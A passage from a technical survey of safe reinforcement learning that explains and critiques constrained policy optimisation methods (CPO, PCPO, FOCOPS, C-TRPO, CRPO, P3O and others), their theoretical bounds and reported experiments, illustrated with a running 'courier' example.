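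Last-iterate guarantees require more. For policies built on fixed features, the regularised method of Ding and colleagues reaches accuracy ε only if the squared errors of its value estimates shrink as ε⁸. Halving ε therefore requires squared errors 256 times smaller, or errors 16 times smaller. Tran and colleagues give a bound that grows at least as the fourteenth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by more than 16,000. They leave neural actor-critic models, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates values, to future work.

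The theorem by Montenegro and colleagues comes closest in form, since it permits continuous actions and any smooth policy that satisfies gradient domination. Citing earlier work, they note that a weak form of gradient domination holds if every direction in parameter space changes the action probabilities noticeably and the policy's features can represent the advantages well. Lu and colleagues object that the first requirement fails even for common linear-feature policies. Large networks probably fail it too, because they usually have many redundant parameters.

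The theory may still help in choosing a method, because it identifies the cause of the oscillations and several ways to dampen them. But a guarantee is a poor predictor of performance. When Lu and colleagues compared methods on a small grid world with 60 features, the regularised method performed poorly despite its last-iterate theorem. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such theorem, did about as well as their own method.

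## Trust-region and projection methods

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017), an extension of TRPO, estimates a new policy's cost before adopting it. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those close to the current policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. A theorem bounds how far the new policy can exceed the limit, but at common settings the bound is too loose to be useful. In experiments, CPO still kept the cost closer to the limit than a learned multiplier did.

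### How wrong the cost estimate can be

CPO has to predict the cost return of a new policy π' from data that the current policy π collected. It uses TRPO's surrogate, with the cost advantage A_i in place of the reward advantage, to get an estimate L_i(π'). The surrogate counts the state visits ρ of π instead of those of π', and all of its error comes from that difference:

J_i(π') − L_i(π') = Σ_s (ρ_π'(s) − ρ_π(s)) Σ_a π'(a|s) A_i(s, a)

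The inner sum is the average cost advantage of the new policy in state s. If ε_i is its largest absolute value in any state, the error is at most ε_i times the total difference in visits.

How much the visits differ depends on how often the two policies act differently. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states that π visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that the visits differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ)² in total, so that

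J_i(π') ≤ L_i(π') + 2γε_i D/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which the policies may disagree, and the other reflects the number of later steps that a disagreement can affect.

D is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, so this bound needs only that average, unlike TRPO's original bound. If the trust region keeps the average below δ, the surrogate underestimates the true cost return by at most √(2δ)γε_i/(1 − γ)².

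### One CPO update

At each update, CPO tries to solve this problem:

maximise L_r(π') subject to L_i(π') ≤ b_i for every i, and average KL(π', π) ≤ δ

Suppose the courier starts at p = 0.2 and δ is 0.01. The trust region lets the first update raise p to about 0.257. It would let the second raise p to 0.318, but the cost limit stops p at 0.3, where it stays. With exact measurements, p does not overshoot 0.3 or cycle.

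For a neural network, CPO replaces the returns with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. With a single constraint and a parameter change x, the problem becomes:

maximise ∇J_r · x

subject to J_c(π) − b + ∇J_c · x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy. When the trust region is active, the solution has the form

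x = H⁻¹(∇J_r − λ∇J_c)/ν

where λ is the multiplier on the cost constraint and ν the multiplier on the trust region. (The original paper swaps the two letters.) To find them, the program computes three numbers:

q = ∇J_rᵀH⁻¹∇J_r, r = ∇J_rᵀH⁻¹∇J_c, s = ∇J_cᵀH⁻¹∇J_c

If the best step reaches both the limit and the edge of the trust region, then

ν = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − (J_c(π) − b)²/s) )

λ = (r + ν(J_c(π) − b))/s

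If the step that most improves reward already satisfies the cost limit, λ is zero. With m constraints, the dual problem has only m + 1 unknowns, however many parameters the network has.

CPO solves for the multipliers from scratch at every update. The courier's λ is 0 in the first update and 0.6 in the second, before any violation has occurred.

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it directly takes too much computation. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates products such as H⁻¹∇J_r without computing the inverse. Because of all these approximations, the proposed step may break the constraints of the original problem. A line search shortens the step until the batch estimates of the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are within their limits.

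If the current policy is far over the limit, no step inside the trust region can bring it back. This happens when the excess cost is greater than √(2δs). CPO then ignores the reward and takes the longest permitted step that lowers the cost:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹∇J_c

Starting from p = 0.5, two such recovery steps take the courier to 0.43 and 0.36, and a normal update then reaches 0.3.

### What the guarantee is worth

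Since CPO requires L_i(π') ≤ b_i, an exact solution of the update problem satisfies

J_i(π') ≤ b_i + √(2δ)γε_i/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_i = 0.1, the bound allows the cost return to exceed its limit by about 140. If costs lie between 0 and 1, no cost return can exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the excess from 140 to 1 by changing only δ would require making δ about 20,000 times smaller. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used cost limits from 0.1 to 10 and a discount factor of 0.995, for which the same calculation gives an excess of about 563.

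The paper also describes an update that subtracts a divergence penalty from the objective and adds another to the estimated cost. If the first policy is feasible, this update guarantees that every later policy is feasible and that the reward return never falls. But the penalties are large when γ is close to 1, so the steps may be tiny.

The surrogate's actual error can be much smaller than the bound, because the bound assumes that the agent's visits shift towards the states where the surrogate is most wrong. The courier's surrogate is exact, yet the bound allows an error of 0.72 in the first update. The term ε_i also shrinks as the step gets smaller and is zero when the two policies are identical. Errors in the surrogate don't accumulate across updates, because each update starts with a new measurement of J_c(π).

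That measurement is noisy, however, and the theorem assumes exact returns and advantages. To allow for errors of all kinds, CPO can use **cost shaping**, which adds a non-negative term to the cost of each step:

c⁺ = c + Δ

A policy that keeps the return of c⁺ within the limit also keeps the true cost return within it. In the experiments, Δ was a small network's estimate of the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. Cost shaping thus acts as a safety margin that grows as an unsafe state becomes more likely. It also gives the agent a cost signal before the first unsafe step, which helps when costs are rare.

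### CPO against a learned multiplier

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method that had the same trust region and line search but learned its multiplier gradually. In the Circle task, the agent earned reward for running around a wide circle and incurred a cost of 1 at every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, it earned 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only Circle. They ran each method 5 times for the point mass and 10 times for the other bodies.

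CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task, and for the point mass it followed the limit nearly exactly. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often over- or under-corrected on the way. With the ant in the Circle task, its cost was roughly acceptable until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could. For the point mass, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

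Most of these curves plot the shaped cost, so they show that CPO enforced the constraint it was given but don't measure how unsafe the agents were. In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO slightly exceeded the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the excess. The baseline was also basic, using the plain multiplier rule with the better of two learning rates. PID control, which reduces overshoot, came three years later.

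### When no feasible update exists

CPO's recovery step does not account for reward, and the trust region limits its length. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), by Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), avoids both limitations. PCPO first takes an ordinary TRPO step, ignoring the constraint. If the predicted cost is then too high, it moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. PCPO computes both steps before collecting new data, so the agent never acts on the intermediate policy, and it needs no line search.

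From p = 0.5, the reward step takes the courier to 0.571, and the projection brings it straight back to 0.3. CPO needed three updates for this. But the move from 0.5 to 0.3 has a KL divergence of about 0.08, eight times what the trust region allows. A surrogate for a network may be quite wrong that far from the data. The theory reflects this. For a feasible policy, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. For an infeasible one, δ in the bound becomes

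δ + (J_c(π) − b)²/(2s)

For the courier this is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, so the permitted excess triples.

The projection can measure distance by KL divergence or by Euclidean distance between parameters. In tests on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks, Yang and colleagues found that the KL version improved reward more steadily, while the Euclidean version kept to the limits better. They suggest that a poor estimate of H can make the KL projection move the policy in a bad direction.

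Across these tasks, "Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" reports 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. The settings probably favoured PCPO, though. All methods used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. This makes CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter but doesn't limit PCPO's projection. With this δ, the courier would need about 29 CPO updates to get from 0.5 to 0.3, but still only one PCPO update.

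Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the trust region and relax the cost constraint instead. Their method, FCPO, starts from the problem

maximise L_r(π') − σ Σ_i [L_i(π') − b_i]₊ subject to average KL(π', π) ≤ δ

With the penalty, every policy in the trust region is allowed, so the update always has a solution and needs no separate recovery rule. With σ = 1, a courier at p = 0.5 lowers p, because each unit of reduction cuts the penalty by 10 and the reward by only 6. If σ is at least as large as the optimal multipliers, the penalty doesn't change the best feasible solution. FCPO splits the problem into simpler updates for the policy, the predicted violation and the multipliers, and trains the policy with PPO-style clipped steps.

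On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, FCPO had the highest reward in every task and kept its average cost below the limit in six, while CPO did so in four. These results are weak evidence because they come from one trained policy per method, which Sun and colleagues tested with ten random seeds while the agent always took its preferred action. Always taking the preferred action changes the policy considerably. In one task, the reward was about 47 during training, when actions were random, and 96 in the test. On one task, the reward and cost entries for CPO and another method are also identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

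### Replacing the matrix inverse with gradient steps

CPO has several sources of error besides sampling noise, including the straight-line and quadratic approximations and the conjugate gradient method. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid these with a method called FOCOPS. They first ignore the network and ask which policy would solve the update problem if any policy were allowed. If the current policy is feasible, the answer is

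π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a))/ν )

This has the same form as the natural policy gradient update for a table of action probabilities. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π* by taking ordinary gradient steps on the KL divergence between the two. It skips states where the policy has already moved too far and stops the update when the average divergence exceeds δ.

Finding the exact λ and ν for each update would take too much computation, so in practice FOCOPS fixes ν and updates λ by the usual multiplier rule, with a cap. As in Lagrangian methods, and unlike in CPO, λ may therefore be wrong for the current update. For example, with λ = 0 and ν = 1.5, a courier at p = 0.5 would move to 0.6, even though it is already over the limit. In two tasks the initial policy was infeasible, which the theory does not allow for, but λ rose until the policy became feasible.

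Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots, with ten seeds each, and limited their speed to half that of an unconstrained agent:

| Robot | Limit | CPO reward | CPO cost | FOCOPS reward | FOCOPS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,406 | 100.3 | 1,830 | 102.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 152.0 | 1,471 | 150.1 | 1,612 | 152.4 |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 1,167 | 80.4 | 1,953 | 81.8 |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 3,953 | 15.8 | 4,530 | 18.6 |
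| Swimmer | 24.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| Walker | 81.9 | 1,040 | 78.1 | 2,486 | 81.3 |

FOCOPS achieved higher reward than CPO on all six robots. Its average cost slightly exceeded the limit on two, by less than the margin of error, while CPO stayed under the limit on all six. CPO left less than 5% of the limit unused on every robot except the humanoid, so using more of the allowed cost is unlikely to explain gains as large as the walker's. On the Circle task from the CPO paper, the ant's reward was 966 with FOCOPS and 391 with CPO, at nearly the same cost.

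In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) introduce CUP, which combines gradient steps with PCPO's two stages. It first improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the cost limit, without linear or quadratic approximations.

CUP also addresses a mismatch between CPO's theory, which uses exact advantages, and its code, which uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE). GAE blends short-term predictions with longer stretches of observed rewards or costs, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the longer stretches. In the CPO experiments with the ant and the humanoid, setting this parameter to 1 for the cost advantages led to badly overestimated cost gradients and unsafe steps, so the final runs used 0.5.

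CUP's main theorem extends the policy-difference bound to GAE and includes CPO's bound as a special case. However, when GAE's λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the error term in the explicit version of the bound grows with the number of states. The theorem helps to justify using GAE, but it doesn't give a useful numerical bound for a robot with continuous joint positions.

### Slowing down near the limit

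Even when a feasible update exists, CPO has another weakness. The cost constraint has no effect on an update until the limit is within reach, so the policy heads straight for the limit, and a small error in the cost estimate is then enough to push it over. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change the shape of the trust region so that the policy slows down earlier. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a second term to the KL divergence that penalises using up the remaining margin m = b − J_c(π). In the version they tested, this replaces the matrix H in the policy update with

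H + (β/m) ∇J_c ∇J_cᵀ

where the user picks β, and the returns and the limit are multiplied by 1 − γ. As m shrinks, steps that change the cost become shorter, while steps that leave it unchanged keep their length. The policy therefore tends to move along the limit instead of into it. With β = 1, the courier goes from 0.2 to about 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29, whereas CPO reached 0.3 in two updates. The method becomes CPO as β approaches zero.

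The objective is still the reward alone, so slowing down does not change which policy is best. For finite problems with a sufficiently flexible policy, Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version with infinitely small steps never leaves the feasible set and converges to the best feasible reward. The practical version can still cross the limit because it estimates the margin. When that happens, it minimises the cost until the policy is back below 80% of the limit, then returns to maximising reward. For the courier, recovery would end at a cost of 2.4 instead of 3. This gap keeps the program from switching back and forth at the limit.

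C-TRPO was compared with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. On average, its final policies met the cost limit, while those of CPO and CUP did not, and its reward was close to the best. It had clearly less strong violation over the whole of training than the other high-reward methods, and about as much as PCPO, which was more conservative. FOCOPS and CUP earned high rewards but accumulated large violations, as expected of methods that rely on a learned multiplier.

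Tests with parts of C-TRPO removed showed that both the new trust region and the stricter recovery threshold reduced violations. The reward began to fall when β was raised above 1, partly because the added term is noisier than the KL divergence. This noise matters most near the limit, where m is small and an error in the measured cost changes β/m the most. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that this may be another reason for the stricter threshold, since the estimates tend to be more reliable when the policy is clearly below the limit.

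## Switching between reward updates and constraint updates

When a policy is badly infeasible, CPO and C-TRPO ignore the reward while they bring it back towards the limit. Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), by Xu and colleagues, separates reward and cost updates throughout training. Each update either raises the reward or lowers one cost, so the method needs no multiplier. A tolerance η determines which kind of update comes next, and the returned policy may exceed the limit by about η.

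### The CRPO algorithm

Each of the T updates has four steps:

1. The program estimates the current policy's action values for the reward and for every cost.
2. It averages each cost's action values over the starting states and the policy's own actions, which gives an estimate Ĵ_i(π) of each cost return without further interaction with the environment.
3. If Ĵ_i(π) ≤ b_i + η for every i, it adds the policy to a set N and takes one step to raise J_r.
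4. Otherwise it picks any constraint that failed the test and takes one step to lower that cost return.

At the end, the program returns a policy drawn at random from N. The updates can use any standard algorithm, such as TRPO or PPO.

Switching between reward and constraint updates comes from convex optimisation. *Algorithms for stochastic optimization with functional or expectation constraints* (Lan and Zhou, 2016) deals with constraints on an expected value. Older methods move every iterate back to the nearest feasible point, which takes too much computation if the constraint is an expectation. Lan and Zhou's alternative handles a single convex constraint, and *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints* (Basu and Nandy, 2019) extended it to several. Returns are not convex in the policy, so CRPO needed a new proof.

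### What the tolerance lets through

Suppose the courier starts at p = 0, moves p by 0.1 per update and knows its costs exactly. With η = 0.5, a policy passes if its cost is at most 3.5. The courier passes at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, fails at 0.4 with a cost of 4, and then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4. Of the first 100 policies, 52 pass, all with costs of at most 3, and 49 of those have p = 0.3. A policy drawn from N has an expected reward of 5.73, below the best feasible 5.8 because N includes the three early policies.

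The random draw matters because a user who keeps the last iterate gets p = 0.3 or p = 0.4, depending on whether the number of updates is odd or even. The program can make the same draw without storing all of N. It keeps one policy, and when the nth policy passes, the new policy replaces the stored one with probability 1/n.

A larger tolerance changes the result:

| Limit in the test | η | Highest cost that passes the test | Long-run values of p | Usual output | Cost | Reward |
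|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 | 5.8 |

In the second row, CRPO works as designed and still returns a policy that exceeds the limit by 1. With smaller steps, the excess could approach the full tolerance of 1.5. The tolerance of 0.5 was harmless only because the steps were so large. With steps of 0.05, a courier at p = 0.35 would pass with a cost of 3.5.

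The third row shows the fix, which is to lower the limit used in the test by a safety margin of η, or η + e if the cost estimates can be wrong by up to e. At least one policy must meet the lower limit, and the theorem then guarantees reward only relative to the best policy that meets it. In the third row that policy earns 4.9, although the run itself earns more.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem covers finite problems in which the policy has one parameter per state-action pair and the updates are natural policy gradient steps. It allows any starting values for these parameters. It also assumes that every policy keeps visiting all states and actions, so that the value estimates can become accurate. With high probability, both the reward gap and the violation of the returned policy are then at most of order

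√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Both bounds are averages over the random draw from N.

The proof tracks the KL divergence D_t between the best feasible policy π* and the current policy π_t, averaged over the states that π* visits. With exact values and step size α, a reward update satisfies

α (J_r(π*) − J_r(π_t)) ≤ D_t − D_{t+1} + Cα²

where C is a constant. A cost update satisfies the same inequality with J_i(π_t) − J_i(π*) in the brackets. CRPO makes such an update only if J_i(π_t) is above b_i + η, and π* costs at most b_i, so the difference in the brackets is more than η. Adding up all T updates gives

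α × (total reward gap of the policies in N) + αη × (number of cost updates) ≤ D_0 + Cα²T

We choose η large enough that the right-hand side is at most αηT/2. If at least half the policies pass, dividing by their number shows that their average reward gap is at most η. If fewer than half pass, the cost updates alone contribute more than the right-hand side, so the total reward gap must be negative. This means the policies in N are better than π* on average, which is possible because they may exceed the limit. The set N can't be empty, because T cost updates would contribute αηT, which is at least twice the right-hand side.

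With α proportional to 1/√T, the right-hand side stays constant as T grows, and the required η shrinks as 1/√T. The argument uses no margin ξ or multiplier, so the theorem requires a feasible policy but not a strictly feasible one.

The tolerance also has to be large enough for the proof to work, and the prescribed value is often enormous:

η = 2√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T) × (3 + D_0 + 3c_max + c_max²)

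Here c_max is the largest reward or cost of a step. For a courier starting at p = 0.5, η is about 633/√T after T updates. In a run of fewer than about 8,000 updates, η is above 7, so even the policy "always fast" passes the test and the cost guarantee is empty. Reaching η = 0.5 takes 1.6 million updates. Each update needs on the order of T steps of value learning, so the total number of these steps grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the accuracy.

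A second theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of m units. The width term in its bounds is 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)), up to constants and logarithms. At γ = 0.99, this term is about 18,000 even with a million hidden units, so for costs of at most 1 the bound is vacuous unless the constants are tiny. A policy can pass the constraint check with an estimated cost as high as b + η, and the prescribed tolerance η contains a term proportional to m/√T, but the stated violation bound omits the factor m.

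### Comparison with primal-dual rates

When Xu and colleagues published CRPO, the best primal-dual bound they cited for function approximation had the violation shrinking as 1/T^(1/4). Cutting that bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many updates, compared with 100 times for CRPO's 1/√T bound. CRPO doesn't have this advantage on finite problems, where the natural policy gradient primal-dual method described earlier also has a 1/√T bound on the average net violation. With sampled data, the work required by the two methods also grows at about the same rate.

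CRPO's constraint test applies to each policy separately, unlike a bound on the net violation. If the estimates are accurate, every policy in N therefore exceeds the limit by at most about η. The reward guarantee covers only the average over N, so a single policy drawn from N can be an early one with low reward.

Later primal-dual methods are designed so that the last policy converges. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), the solution of the regularised problem exceeds each limit by exactly μ times that constraint's multiplier, where μ is the strength of the regularisation. The violation is therefore largest for the limits that reduce reward the most. CRPO instead uses the same tolerance η for every constraint, whatever the units of its cost.

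### Experiments

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 per step. It incurs a cost of 1 when the cart is in one of five forbidden strips, and another when the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link arm, and the costs penalise turning force applied while a link swings anticlockwise.

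The CRPO paper compared CRPO with a primal-dual method, using TRPO for both and ten seeds per task. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits and got below them sooner. The primal-dual method also ended with a feasible policy, but it over- or under-enforced the limits during training and earned less reward. Its best multiplier learning rate was ten times higher on Cartpole (0.005) than on Acrobot (0.0005), so a value tuned on one task would have been wrong for the other.

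These results are good evidence against a plain multiplier that starts at zero, but the comparison didn't include PID control or CPO. The theorem doesn't directly cover the tested implementations, because they used TRPO steps and networks with two hidden layers.

The evidence that the tolerance η needs no tuning comes only from Acrobot, where learning curves for η = 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 were almost the same. This may be because even a tolerance of 10 is small next to the cost limit, as an Acrobot episode lasts 500 steps and each cost can reach 500. In the courier example, raising η from 0.5 to 1.5 turned a feasible output into an infeasible one.

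### Immediate response and noise

CRPO's main practical advantage over a multiplier is that it returns to reward updates as soon as the policy passes the constraint check, whereas a multiplier can stay too high long after a violation has ended. A courier that starts at p = 1 makes seven cost updates, reaches p = 0.3, and then begins to alternate between reward and cost updates.

CRPO still balances reward against cost, but through how often it makes each update. A natural policy gradient step on the courier's reward raises the log-odds of "fast" by 6α, and a step on its cost lowers them by 10α. To stay near the limit, the courier needs about three cost updates for every five reward updates, a ratio of 0.6, which equals the optimal multiplier λ*. Nobody has to choose this ratio or a learning rate for it, which supports the claim that CRPO is easier to tune.

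An immediate response lets a single noisy estimate determine the direction of the whole update, whereas a multiplier averages out some of the noise because it changes only a little each time. Suppose the courier's cost estimates have a standard error of 1, with η = 0.5 and steps of 0.1. A policy with a true cost of 4 then passes 31% of the time, and one with a true cost of 3 fails 31% of the time. In the long run, about a quarter of the policies in N have a true cost of 4 or more, although the average is still 3. The theorem avoids this by requiring very accurate value estimates before every update. With a practical batch size, the designer can average cost estimates over several updates, which slows the response, or lower the limit in the test, which gives up some reward.

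### When cost updates dominate

Switching methods don't need a feasible starting policy, but starting far above the cost limit can still do harm, because the reward has no influence on training until a policy passes the constraint test. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, switching methods do little except reduce cost, and so perform poorly on the task. They did not test CRPO because they found no public code for it.

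A similar problem provably affects CPO when the limit is zero. For example, suppose an agent can enter a room where one action earns reward and another incurs a cost. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. CPO's recovery step also makes entering less likely, since an agent that stays outside can't incur the cost, and later updates never reverse this. CRPO's cost updates also make entering less likely, but CRPO resumes reward updates once the cost is within η of the limit. For finite problems, its theorem rules out a permanent loss of more than about η.

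SB-TRPO, proposed by Wagner and colleagues, does not use separate phases for reward and cost. It computes one step that raises reward and another that lowers cost, then combines them, giving the cost step just enough weight to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest predicted cost reduction. They used a fraction of 0.75 and a cost limit of zero. In a task where a simulated car drives in circles, SB-TRPO and CPO both completed 99% of episodes without an unsafe step, but SB-TRPO earned a reward of 7.5 and CPO earned 0.96. In a harder navigation task, SB-TRPO earned 2.1 and completed 66% of episodes without an unsafe step, while CPO earned −0.89 and completed 82%. SB-TRPO does not directly support positive limits, so it can't replace CRPO for a courier with a budget of 3.

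### Softer switches

In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) attribute CRPO's oscillation to conflicting gradients, where a step that helps one objective undoes progress on the other. Their method, PCRPO, uses both gradients while the cost is in a band around the limit. It makes cost updates above the band and reward updates below it. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) builds on the same rule.

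Inside the band, the program compares the direction g_r that raises reward with the direction g_c that lowers cost. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, it averages them. Otherwise it first removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

and likewise for g_c⁺. Take g_r = (3, 0) and g_c = (−0.6, 0.8). Their plain average, (1.2, 0.4), would raise the cost because the reward gradient is so much longer. After the correction the average is (0.96, 1.12), which improves both.

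Under this rule the courier no longer oscillates, but its final policy depends on where it starts. Its two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so nothing remains after the correction and p stops changing anywhere inside the band. If the band runs from a cost of 1.5 to 4.5, a courier that starts at p = 0 stops at 0.2 and earns 5.2, while one that starts at p = 1 stops at 0.4, where its cost is over the limit. A policy with more parameters stops only where no small change improves both objectives, but such points can also lie on either side of the limit. Gu and colleagues report a better balance of reward and safety than several earlier methods on two sets of benchmark tasks.

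### Several constraints and uncertain models

CRPO may pick any constraint that fails the test, and the proof works for every choice because π* satisfies them all. In practice, the choice affects performance. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that CRPO earned high rewards when constraints conflicted, and credits random selection among them with helping it escape poor local optima. But CRPO failed to keep within the limits when constraints were redundant. If five of six violated constraints measure nearly the same thing, random selection uses five sixths of the constraint updates on them and neglects the other one. The paper's method removes redundant and conflicting constraints before choosing, and achieved high rewards with small violations.

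Switching has a clearer theoretical advantage in worst-case problems with uncertain transition probabilities, where the duality gap can be positive. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, point out that combining reward and cost in one objective is also a problem because the worst transition probabilities for the reward may differ from the worst ones for the cost. An algorithm that improves one return at a time only has to consider one worst case at a time. Their algorithm lowers the cost while a constraint is violated and raises the reward otherwise, and they prove that it finds a feasible policy within ε of the best reward after on the order of 1/ε² updates.

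*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* adapts CRPO to model uncertainty. If the uncertainty is small enough, the adapted method converges at the best possible rate for ordinary constrained problems. In a grid world and a task where a car must climb a hill, it stayed within the limits in the worst case, while the original CRPO could break them. According to the paper, a positive duality gap doesn't prove that primal-dual methods must fail.

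## Fixed penalties, exact penalties and barrier functions

Penalty and barrier methods combine reward and cost in a single objective that an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can maximise. Like switching methods, they need no learned multiplier, but switching methods work on one return at a time. The result depends heavily on the shape of the penalty, and most of all on whether it applies to costs within the limit.

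### Penalising all cost

The simplest penalty is a fixed weight on the whole cost return. Achiam and colleagues tested this on Ant-Circle, their Circle task with the four-legged robot, using TRPO and weights of 1, 5 and 50 on the shaped cost. With a weight of 1, the ant maximised reward but incurred massive costs, while with a weight of 5 it minimised cost and never learned to earn any reward.

A weight between 1 and 5 might have worked, but a fixed weight also penalises cost that the limit permits. An untrained ant gets little reward for moving, so a weight of 5 probably made avoiding all cost more rewarding than learning to run.

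### Penalising only the excess

An exact penalty applies only above the limit, where each unit of excess cost reduces the objective by κ:

maximise J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − b)

Here κ is a penalty weight, not a safety margin. The courier's objective rises with p up to 0.3, and beyond that its slope is 6 − 10κ. With κ = 0.5 the slope is positive, so the best choice is p = 1. With κ = 1 the slope is negative, so the best choice is p = 0.3. A fixed weight of 1 on the whole cost would give p = 0.

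Any κ above the optimal multiplier λ* = 0.6 gives the same answer, so the designer needs only an upper bound on λ*. Strict feasibility provides one, which for the courier is 10/3. The reason that such a κ is enough is short. If κ is at least λ*, every policy satisfies

J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − b) ≤ J_r(π) − λ*(J_c(π) − b) ≤ J_r*

The second step uses the zero duality gap. No policy therefore has a penalised objective above J_r*, and the best feasible policy reaches that value. If κ is strictly greater than λ*, any policy that exceeds the limit has a penalised objective below J_r*.

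*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for a single policy update. Its theorem also allows κ to equal the largest multiplier, but equality is not enough, because in the courier example with κ = 0.6, every p from 0.3 to 1 has the same penalised value, 5.8.

The proof also requires the solution of the constrained problem to maximise the Lagrangian, which may not hold for a neural network. Suppose the courier could use only deterministic policies. "Always fast" would have a penalised value of 10 − 7κ and "always slow" a value of 4, so κ would have to exceed 6/7 for "always slow" to score higher. With κ = 0.7, which is above λ*, the policy with the highest penalised value would still break the limit.

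### P3O: an exact penalty inside PPO

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues build on this penalty is called P3O. It maximises

clipped reward surrogate − κ · Σ_i max(0, clipped cost surrogate_i + (1 − γ)(J_i(π) − b_i))

P3O clips costs pessimistically, as PPO does rewards. Once an action's probability has changed by more than the set ratio, reducing the cost further no longer improves the objective, but any increase in cost is still counted. With κ = 1 and a clip setting of 0.2, a courier at p = 0.5 moves to 0.4, then 0.32, then 0.3, and stays there. P3O uses the same objective whether or not the policy is feasible, so it needs no separate recovery step. FCPO later put the same kind of penalty inside a trust region.

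On Ant-Circle with a cost limit of 50, P3O earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, averaged over five seeds. CPO earned 214 at a cost of 58, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 190 at a cost of 28. Some of P3O's gain over PPO-Lagrangian probably comes from using more of the allowed cost, but P3O beat CPO on both reward and cost. On Point-Gather, the apple-and-bomb task with a point mass, P3O earned 4.57 and FOCOPS earned 3.14, both at a cost of 0.51. That exceeds the limit of 0.5 by less than the margin of error.

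In a navigation task with separate limits for hazards and pillars, the untrained agent broke the hazard limit but rarely hit a pillar. The pillar limit became harder to meet as the agent learned to move faster, but P3O still ended within both limits. When the objective included only one of the two costs, the other exceeded its limit.

### When the penalty weight is too large

Any κ above λ* works when the costs are known exactly, but a very large κ is risky in P3O. The algorithm estimates a new policy's cost from the states that the current policy visited, and κ multiplies the error in that estimate. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error in the objective grows in proportion to κm√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. If κ doubles, δ must therefore fall to a quarter of its value to keep the same bound.

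Sampling noise does similar damage. Suppose the courier takes one small step per batch and its cost estimates have a standard error of 1. The penalty acts at full strength when an estimate is above 3 and not at all otherwise. On average, p stops moving when a fraction 0.6/κ of the estimates are above the limit:

| κ | Estimates above the limit | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3.25 | 5.95 |
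| 2 | 30% | 2.48 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 6% | 1.45 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.49 | 4.29 |

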